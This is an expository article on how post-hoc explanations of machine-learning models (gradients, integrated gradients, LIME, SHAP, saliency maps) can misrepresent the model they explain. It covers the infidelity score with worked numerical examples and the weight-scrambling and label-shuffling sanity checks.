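# Explanation infidelity: when a post-hoc explanation contradicts the model it explains

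## What it means for an explanation to contradict the model

Many machine-learning models are too complicated for a person to follow from input to output, so their users rely on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's decisions made afterwards by a separate procedure. Such an account can be wrong about how the model decides, a failure called infidelity.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict whether a person would die within five years, using the records of 25,535 people from an American health survey. The model was a weighted sum of four inputs: age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. It did not use body mass index (BMI). They then explained the model's predictions with two versions of SHAP, a widely used explanation method. One version gave BMI no credit. The other gave BMI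 some of the credit and reduced the shares of the four inputs, because BMI correlates with them. Anyone who took the second explanation as a description of the model would wrongly believe that the model uses BMI.

The error is easy to catch here because the model is a formula with four terms. Nobody can understand a large neural network by reading its formula, so people want an explanation and may not notice if it is false.

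### The model as a function, the explanation as a claim

A trained model is a function $f$ that maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features to a score $f(x)$, such as the probability that a borrower will default. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the score might be the network's output for the label "dog". Once training ends, $f$ is fixed, so statements about it are true or false.

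A post-hoc explanation usually takes one of two forms. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction, while a rationale names a subset of the input as the reason, without numbers. Both forms can be read in more than one way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that one reader may take a rationale to mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and another that those words alone would be enough to produce it. An attribution may be a forecast of how the score will change when a feature changes, or only a ranking of the features. Nobody can check whether an explanation is true until someone specifies which claim it makes.

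### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$: the rate at which the score changes as feature $i$ moves slightly. Many image heatmaps show its size at each pixel. Because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of $x$, it can miss a large effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, say), and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from there to $x$:

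$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the rest, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole rise. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, but they depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. The correct attribution is one half for each feature from the baseline $(0,0)$, but 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ from the baseline $(1,0)$.

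LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's outputs. It makes perturbed copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, collects the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple model $g$ to those scores, usually a linear one. Copies close to the original count for more:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

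Here $z$ is a perturbed copy of the input $x$, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts of the input $z$ keeps, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated explanations. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if $f$ is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The explanation's vocabulary can also be too limited. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can express that.

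SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected score when one knows only the features in the set $S$. Add the features one at a time, note how far each one moves $v$ as it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. The result for feature $i$ is its Shapley value:

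$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the full set of features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, so most software estimates the Shapley values. One common estimator is the LIME regression with weights that Lundberg and Lee proved recover these values.

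The formula does not specify how to handle an unknown feature. Conditional SHAP (Chen and colleagues call it observational) averages the score over cases that share the known values, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The two methods give different results when features are correlated, as happened with BMI. Knowing a person's BMI helps predict their waist size and so changes the expected score, even though the model does not use BMI.

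Chen and colleagues do not regard conditional SHAP as a mistake. They call it "true to the data" and the interventional version "true to the model", and they tested each on a task that suits it. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40. On a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features with interventional SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. The weight on BMI correctly describes the data, but it becomes unfaithful when someone presents it as a description of what the model uses.

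### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Infidelity is a lack of faithfulness: what the explanation states or implies about the model is false. (The infidelity score, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is one particular measure of it, and other measures can rank the same explanations the opposite way.)

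An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the model, and the reverse is also possible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was true would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of why.

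An explanation can also be medically absurd and still be true of the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss neural networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Some heatmaps highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the image, which no radiologist would accept as a sign of disease. Yet swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the network's output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size.

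Some infidelity may be unavoidable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of opaque models must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and the original would not be needed. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every approximation to fail on some inputs, but they conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness and ask how much is enough for a given use. Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to reproduce everything the model does. A narrower statement, such as "a higher income would have raised this score", can be true even though it describes very little of the model.

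### Four forms of contradiction

An explanation can contradict a model in four ways.

- It names a feature that the model does not use, as with BMI. Exact arithmetic is no protection: *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions in which a feature irrelevant to the prediction has a non-zero Shapley value.
- It omits a feature on which the model depends. A gradient of zero at $x = 2$ in the example above suggests that $x$ does not matter, when $x$ accounts for the whole output.
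- It gets the direction of an effect wrong. In controlled tests, *AttributionLab* (2023) found that DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, located the relevant features well but was poor at telling which of them raised the score and which lowered it. A borrower who relied on a reversed sign would change the right thing in the wrong direction.
- It describes steps that the model does not take. Suppose a network computes $\tfrac{1}{4}\bigl[(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2\bigr]$. The result always equals $x_1 x_2$, so the description "it multiplies the first input by the second" predicts every output correctly, but the network performs no such operation.

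Changing the inputs and watching the score can show that an explanation has the wrong feature or the wrong sign. Checking a claim about steps requires looking inside the network, because a network that multiplied $x_1$ by $x_2$ directly would respond to every input change in the same way. Integrated gradients cannot distinguish those two networks either, by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require two networks with equal outputs on all inputs to receive equal attributions, because they hold that credit for an output should not depend on implementation details.

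### Matching the outputs and matching the process

An explanation can be judged by whether it matches the model's outputs or by whether it matches the process that produces them. Rudin warns that an explanation model may match an opaque model's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different features.

Suppose that in a lender's data, every applicant with a high income lives in one postcode and every applicant with a low income lives in another. Income and postcode are each coded as 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The lender's model uses only income. Someone builds an imitation of it that uses only postcode.

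| Income | Postcode | Occurs in the data | Model's score | Imitation's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The imitation agrees with the lender's model on every case in the data, but it is a false account of how that model works. A rejected applicant who believed it might move house and would be rejected again.

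More data of the same kind would not help. Oh and Jin make this argument about a medical model that might rely either on disease or on how the patient lay for the X-ray. As long as the two go together, both possible models give the same validation results. Only a case where disease and position don't go together can distinguish them, and someone has to create it deliberately. Oh and Jin are concerned with whether a model has captured the world, but the same reasoning applies to whether an explanation has captured a model. The lender can easily create such a case by submitting an invented application with a high income and the poorer postcode, then checking the score.

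SHAP illustrates why that choice matters. If half the applicants are of each kind, conditional SHAP gives income and postcode a quarter each when explaining the score of an applicant with a high income. It gives the same answer for the imitation, because it uses only combinations that occur in the data, and the two functions are identical on those. Interventional SHAP correctly gives income one half and postcode nothing for the lender's model, and the reverse for the imitation, but it does so by scoring applicants who do not exist. That does no harm in this toy model. A real network, however, may behave erratically on inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data, and an attribution that relies on such inputs can pick up that behaviour.

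Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes, often without stating it, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report this assumption without endorsing it. The postcode imitation is a counterexample if "the same predictions" means predictions on the available data. If it means predictions on every possible input, the imitation is not a counterexample, but the two ways of computing $x_1 x_2$ are.

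### Distillation is also post-hoc

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student is readable, people can study it in place of the teacher. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, describe the classic version, which fits a decision tree to the opaque model's predictions and then explains each prediction by the conditions along its path through the tree. Unlike an attribution, which covers one prediction at a time, a student covers them all, and anyone with access to both models can measure how often the two agree.

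Distillation is as post-hoc as SHAP, since it applies a separate procedure to a finished model. It also overlaps with post-hoc attribution, because LIME in effect trains a tiny student on the teacher's scores around a single input. The alternative to post-hoc methods is an inherently interpretable model, whose own structure or training supplies the explanation. Rudin recommends such models for high-stakes decisions, while Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs testing.

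Distillation could produce the postcode imitation. A student trained on the lender's data would agree perfectly with the lender's model whether it used income or postcode, so nothing in training would favour income. Rudin objects that an explanation model with 90% agreement is wrong one time in ten, but a student that used postcode would give the wrong reason every time despite its perfect agreement.

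## The infidelity score and what it measures

The postcode imitation fails as an explanation because it gives a wrong forecast for an applicant who changes income but not postcode. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced a measure of this kind of failure in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They treat a feature attribution as a forecast of how much the model's score will move when the input changes. The infidelity score is the average squared error of these forecasts over many changes, so a lower score is better.

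### The definition

For a model $f$, an input $x$ and an attribution $\phi$, the score is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu_I}\Bigl[\bigl(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The perturbation $I$ is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each feature, to subtract from $x$, so $x - I$ is the changed input. The difference $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual drop in the model's score. The product $I \cdot \phi = I_1\phi_1 + \dots + I_d\phi_d$ is the predicted drop, the sum of each feature's attribution times the amount subtracted from that feature. The perturbations are drawn from the probability distribution $\mu_I$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. Researchers estimate that average from a sample, and Yeh and colleagues used 1,000 perturbations.

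The formula multiplies $\phi_i$ by the size of the change in the feature, so $\phi_i$ has to be a rate, the change in score per unit of the feature. The gradient is a rate, but Shapley values and integrated gradients are totals that divide up the whole difference in score from a baseline. For $f = 3x$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the rate is 3 and the total is 6. Removing the feature subtracts 2 from $x$, so using the rate gives the correct drop of $2 \times 3 = 6$, while using the total gives $2 \times 6 = 12$. For totals, $I \cdot \phi$ therefore has to be replaced by the sum of $\phi_i$ over the removed features. Yeh and colleagues call rates "local" and totals "global", and advise comparing explanations only with others of the same kind.

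An earlier measure, from Ancona and colleagues in 2018, set groups of features to zero and correlated the drop in the model's output with the sum of their attributions. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error, which is easier to minimise, and allowed any perturbation. One can move the whole input to a baseline, move only some features there, add random noise to the baseline, or draw the baseline from several candidates. For images, they propose removing random square patches, because when scattered pixels are deleted, the neighbouring pixels still show most of the lost information. The formula doesn't specify which perturbation to use, so whoever computes the score has to choose.

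### A model that multiplies two inputs

A small example shows how much depends on that choice. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, explained at the point $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, where rates and totals are on the same scale. Let $I$ be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$ with equal probability, which removes the first input, the second, or both. The model's score falls from 1 to 0 in all three cases, while the attribution forecasts drops of $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2$. The infidelity score is therefore

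$$\tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[(\phi_1 - 1)^2 + (\phi_2 - 1)^2 + (\phi_1 + \phi_2 - 1)^2\bigr]$$

The gradient at this point is $(1,1)$. It correctly predicts the drop when one input is removed, but predicts a drop of 2 instead of 1 when both are removed, so its score is $1/3$. The Shapley values, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, correctly predict the drop when both inputs are removed but underestimate it by $1/2$ when either is removed alone, so their score is $1/6$. The lowest possible score is $1/9$, for $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, whose prediction is off by $1/3$ for every removal.

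No attribution can score zero here, because that would require $\phi_1 = 1$, $\phi_2 = 1$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$ all at once. The remaining error arises because each input's effect on the model depends on the other input, not because the explanation is faulty. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the lowest attainable score. The score also depends on the units of the model's output, so doubling both the outputs and the attributions multiplies every infidelity score by four.

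The attribution $(1,0)$ gives $x_2$ no role, although setting $x_2$ to zero reduces the output to zero. It correctly predicts the effect of removing $x_1$ alone or both inputs together, but not the effect of removing $x_2$ alone, so it scores $1/3$. The gradient gets the same score for a very different error. It correctly describes the slope at $(1,1)$ but poorly predicts the effect of a large joint change, whereas $(1,0)$ omits one of the two inputs the model uses.

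Other perturbations produce other rankings:

| Attribution | All three removals equally likely | One input at a time | Both inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient $(1, 1)$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

If both inputs are always removed together, only the sum of the attributions matters. Every pair that adds up to 1 then gets a perfect score, including $(1,0)$ and even $(100, -99)$. The lender's data, in which income and postcode always varied together, had the same defect. Milder changes to the distribution of removals also affect the scores. If the joint removal has probability $1/2$ and each single removal $1/4$, the attribution $(1,0)$ scores $1/4$, which is better than the gradient's $1/2$.

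With suitable perturbations, the infidelity score can detect when an explanation wrongly credits a feature, wrongly omits one, or reverses the sign of a feature's effect. Because the score uses only the model's outputs, it cannot detect a false description of the model's steps.

### The attribution with the lowest score

Finding the best attribution for a given set of perturbations is an ordinary least-squares problem. Each perturbation $I$ is a data point, the actual drop $\Delta(I) = f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the value to predict, and $\phi$ holds the coefficients. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives

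$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\bigl[I I^\top\bigr]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[I\, \Delta(I)\bigr]$$

The matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ measures how strongly each pair of features changes together. In the product example, with all three removals equally likely, the equations are $2\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 2$ and $\phi_1 + 2\phi_2 = 2$, so both attributions are $\tfrac23$. With only the joint removal, the two equations are identical, so the matrix has no inverse and many attributions tie for best.

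LIME solves a similar regression. Yeh and colleagues also rewrite the optimum as a weighted average of integrated gradients, each taken along the line from a changed input $x - I$ to $x$.

Several familiar methods turn out to be the optimum for some perturbation:

- Changing one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount gives the gradient.
- Removing one feature at a time gives occlusion, a method that records how far the score falls when each feature disappears.
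- Removing random groups of features, with the probabilities that the Shapley formula implies, gives Shapley values.
- Moving the whole input to a fixed baseline gives any attribution that satisfies completeness. Integrated gradients is one of several that do, and they all score zero.

The product example shows how these methods are related. Suppose that the joint removal counts $w$ times as much as each single removal. The best attribution is then

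$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \frac{1 + w}{1 + 2w}$$

At $w = 0$ both values are 1, the same as occlusion gives. At $w = 1$ they are $\tfrac23$, and as $w \to \infty$ they approach the Shapley values, which are both $\tfrac12$. These attributions differ only in how much weight they put on one question about the model, so they are not rival accounts of it.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, carried this idea further by showing that eight popular methods all fit a linear approximation to the model around the input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs count and in whether they fit the model's outputs or its slopes. The researchers also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one set of nearby inputs, there is another set on which its largest error is at least as large as the gap between the model and the closest linear model.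 This gap is zero when the model is itself linear, so they proposed that every method should at least recover a linear model exactly.

Comparing explanations by infidelity makes little sense without naming the perturbations. Shanklin and colleagues add that the choice of perturbations needs to be justified by the explanation's purpose. They also prove that the score can rank explanations in the opposite order to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures covered later in the discussion of credit denials.

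### Stability and smoothing

Yeh and colleagues pair the infidelity score with a measure of stability. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(f, y) - \phi(f, x)\|$$

If imperceptible changes to a few pixels completely change an explanation, people have a reason to distrust it and an attacker has a way to manipulate it. But stability alone isn't enough, because a procedure that returned the same heatmap for every image would have a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value, and would reveal nothing about the model. An explanation should also sometimes change with the input, as the gradient of $x_1 x_2$ does, since it equals $(x_2, x_1)$.

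*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a trade-off in which steadier explanations fit the model less well, with the constant explanation as the extreme. Yeh and colleagues found that this trade-off does not always hold. They smoothed explanations by computing them for many slightly altered copies of the input and averaging the results. For gradients, this is an existing method called SmoothGrad.

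A function $f(a,b)$ that resembles a staircase illustrates the benefit of smoothing. When $a$ is larger than $b$, $f$ rises with $a$ alone if the whole-number part of $a - b$ is even, and with $b$ alone if it is odd. At $(20, 11.9)$ the difference is 8.1, the function equals 16 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, which suggests that $b$ does not matter. At $(20, 12.1)$ the gradient is $(0,1)$. Yet raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the function from 16 to 18. Averaged over a wide region, the gradient is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which predicts a rise of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. The smoothed explanation is steadier and more accurate here.

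The general result is a bound. If $\phi_k$ is the smoothed explanation, its infidelity is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original explanation in the neighbourhood. $C_1$ is small when the model responds to perturbations in nearly the same way throughout the neighbourhood, compared with the errors of the explanations there. $C_2$ is small when those errors point in different directions and cancel in the average. Smoothing therefore helps when the explanation is jumpy and the model is not. The bound works only if $C_1$ is below $1/4$, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative, and this is a stricter condition than the one in the paper.

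Too much smoothing increases infidelity. When Yeh and colleagues widened the averaging region on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, infidelity fell and then rose again, while sensitivity kept falling. Sarpong and Commey describe the tension as one between accuracy at the point $x$ itself and accuracy averaged over the surrounding region.

Both measures also fell when Yeh and colleagues switched to a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause mistakes. The gradient's infidelity dropped from 2.42 to 0.36, and the infidelity of the attribution they had optimised for their perturbations dropped from 0.46 to 0.06. That attribution is meant to have the lowest attainable score for either model, so a better explanation cannot account for its drop. The second model was easier to predict, either because it was closer to linear or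 because its output changed less.

### Results on images

The main experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs), with averages over 50 images. Yeh and colleagues perturbed each image by removing random squares and compared several standard methods with "Square", the least-squares optimum for exactly those removals. They calculated the optimum from 20,000 sampled perturbations. The infidelity scores for explanations in the form of totals were as follows:

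| Explanation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Square has by far the lowest score throughout the table, which Yeh and colleagues call "as expected" because Square minimises the quantity being measured. When they ran the comparison with the perturbations that define Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest score. SHAP may come second in the table for a similar reason, since removing groups of pixels is closer to removing squares than the tiny changes behind the gradient are. The scores measure how well each method predicts the effect of deleting squares, so they don't establish that Square is the most accurate explanation of the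 network in general.

The results for smoothing are better evidence, because nobody had fitted SmoothGrad to the square removals. It lowered the infidelity score in every comparison in the table, though only slightly on ImageNet. Square, the winner on infidelity, was not consistently stable. Its max-sensitivity was the lowest of all the methods on MNIST, at 0.24, but the highest on ImageNet, at 1.33, compared with 0.48 for smoothed integrated gradients.

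Before computing infidelity, Yeh and colleagues rescaled each explanation to give it the best possible score, so the figures in the table compare the pattern of the attributions and not their overall size. In the product example with three equally likely removals, rescaling would turn both the gradient and the Shapley values into $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, and both would score $1/9$. The attribution $(1,0)$ would stay at $1/3$. Rescaling thus separates $(1,0)$, which omits a feature, from the gradient, which only overstates the effects, but the score no longer tests whether the sizes are right.

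### The picture-or-caption experiment

To test whether a lower score helps people, Yeh and colleagues needed to know in advance what a model based its predictions on. They built images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. In one version of the data, the picture always matched the caption. In the other, they replaced 60% of the pictures at random, which made the caption more reliable than the picture.

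They trained a model on each version, and both were more than 95% accurate. The first model was 90% accurate with the picture alone and 50% with the caption alone, no better than guessing between two classes. The second was 98% accurate with the caption alone and 50% with the picture alone. So the first model relied on the picture and the second on the caption.

Sixteen people then saw an image, the model's prediction and a heatmap, and had to say which half the model had used. Each person did this for both models with four kinds of heatmap.

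| Explanation | Infidelity | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Optimised for this task | 0.00 | 0.88 |

People answer more accurately as infidelity falls, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that the score generally agrees with human judgement. A strength of the design is that it checks people's answers against a known fact about the model. Asking them whether a heatmap looks convincing would measure plausibility instead.

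However, the trend is much weaker than it looks in the table. With sixteen people and two models, there were 32 answers for each kind of heatmap, so the accuracies correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers, and guessing would give 16 on average. The three standard methods are indistinguishable from guessing and from one another, although their infidelity scores range from 0.35 to 0.55, so the trend depends entirely on the last row.

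That row has the same problem as Square, but worse. The perturbation behind the optimised heatmap removed either the left or right half of the image, so the heatmap showed how far the score fell without each half, which is almost exactly what people were asked. The experiment shows that an explanation built around the right question can help people a great deal when standard heatmaps leave them guessing, but not that, among explanations built without knowledge of the question, the one with the lower infidelity score will be more useful. A fairer test would optimise the explanation for one set of perturbations, such as small squares, and then ask people about something else.

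### How researchers use the score now

The infidelity score is still widely used. Sarpong and Commey describe infidelity and sensitivity as standard measures, and say the main limitation of infidelity is that it depends on the perturbation distribution. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reports several measures from Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations. It emphasizes infidelity because that measure tests whether an explanation captures the direction in which a change to the input moves the model's score.

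*FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of integrated gradients, estimates infidelity from 50 random perturbations per image. Instead of removing squares, each perturbation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the product example, noise of that size gives the gradient a score of 0.00000016, the Shapley values 0.0002 and the attribution $(1,0)$ 0.0004. The gradient did worse than the Shapley values when whole inputs were removed, but under this noise it is the best attribution possible. Two papers that both report "infidelity" can therefore rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

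Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested the score itself. On 13 tabular datasets, they took explanations from four methods, damaged them, and checked whether each of six quality measures rated the intact version as better. Each explanation has one curve per feature, showing the effect of each value the feature can take. One kind of damage added random noise to the curves. Another shuffled the effects within each curve, so that the effect of a high income might be assigned to a low one.

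Infidelity ranked the intact explanation higher in 76% of cases when the noise was mild and 96% when it was heavy. With shuffled curves, it did so in only 35% of cases, which is below chance. Faithfulness correlation, a measure resembling the one from Ancona and colleagues, ranked the intact explanation higher more than 99% of the time on the same shuffled curves. Selbæk and Hammer point out that shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged, and argue that the infidelity score mostly measures size.

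A mismatch of units may be part of the cause. Selbæk and Hammer used small Gaussian perturbations, for which the formula needs slopes, but their curves hold totals measured from an average. If they did not convert the totals, the score would compare totals with slopes. For a feature with a straight-line effect, the average squared gap between the two depends only on the mean and spread of the totals, which shuffling does not change. Selbæk and Hammer allow that the measures might have ranked differently if they had damaged the attributions directly instead of the curves, but they hold that a measure that scores a shuffled explanation better than an intact one is not measuring faithfulness.

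## Image heatmaps tested by scrambling and retraining the model

Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations to see whether their scores on the quality measures fell. The reverse experiment is to damage the model and see whether its explanations change. Researchers have mostly done this with saliency maps, heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly matter to an image classifier. If a map looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, the map did not describe what the network had learned.

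### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One scrambles the network's weights, the numbers set during training. In a network trained on ImageNet photographs, they replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers. They then worked towards the input in 17 steps, recomputing the map each time and comparing it with the original. In a variant, they scrambled a single layer and left the others intact.

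The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only guess on new images. If a model trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps would not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map by weighting the features in the network's last convolutional layer by their effect on the score. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives much cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps did change when the labels were shuffled, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so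 a viewer could find them plausible. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, and the pixels with the largest attributions stayed much the same. But when the comparison included whether each attribution was positive or negative, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had been scrambled. A heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution does not reveal this change.

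The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is black, that difference is zero everywhere except on the digit, so even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit.

### Why a map of edges looks convincing

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles that of guided backpropagation. They traced the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image.

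A gradient heatmap can mark an edge even when the network's weights are untrained, as an example with one row of pixels shows. Each unit adds its own pixel to twice the pixel on its right, subtracts twice the pixel on its left, and applies a ReLU to the result. The network's output is the sum of all the units. Suppose the pixels have brightness 1 up to some point and 0.2 beyond it. In the flat parts every unit is active, so the gradient at each pixel is $-2 + 1 + 2 = 1$. At the border, two units have negative sums, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the gradients at the four nearest pixels become 3, 2, −2 and −1.

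The borders in a photograph are mostly the outlines of objects. A viewer who sees a bird's outline lit up under the label "bird" is likely to conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, because a person would. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. The map would look just as plausible if the network had learned nothing.

### Objections to the scrambling tests

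A map can also stay the same for legitimate reasons. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a standard image of a digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may do so too, so similar maps might both be correct.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what an untrained one responds to. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test using digits with an added shape, where one network had to name the digit and another the shape. These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. But its maps of ordinary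 photographs still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so the results don't make those maps any more informative.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the weight-scrambling test to rank explanation methods. Guided backpropagation does badly on that test, but they found that it beat the gradient and integrated gradients on another, which blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 photographs and recorded the fall in the network's score.

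The scrambling test gives better scores to noisier heatmaps. The usual measure of similarity between two maps is lowest when they are uncorrelated, so a method that returned random dots would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which makes them more likely to pass.

Scrambling the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful heatmap should show the lake as dark both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to outweigh weak ones, even when the weights are random. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, the strong ones ten times larger. When the strong signals raise the unit's activation, the weak ones have only about a 3% chance of raising it more, according to a formula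 that Binder and colleagues derive. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its output scores stayed close to the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

Yona and Greenfeld, like Binder and colleagues, accept the test's premise that an explanation should depend on the model. But the test can only rule methods out. If a map stays the same when the network's behaviour changes, it is unfaithful to at least one of the two networks, but it may change and still be wrong about both.

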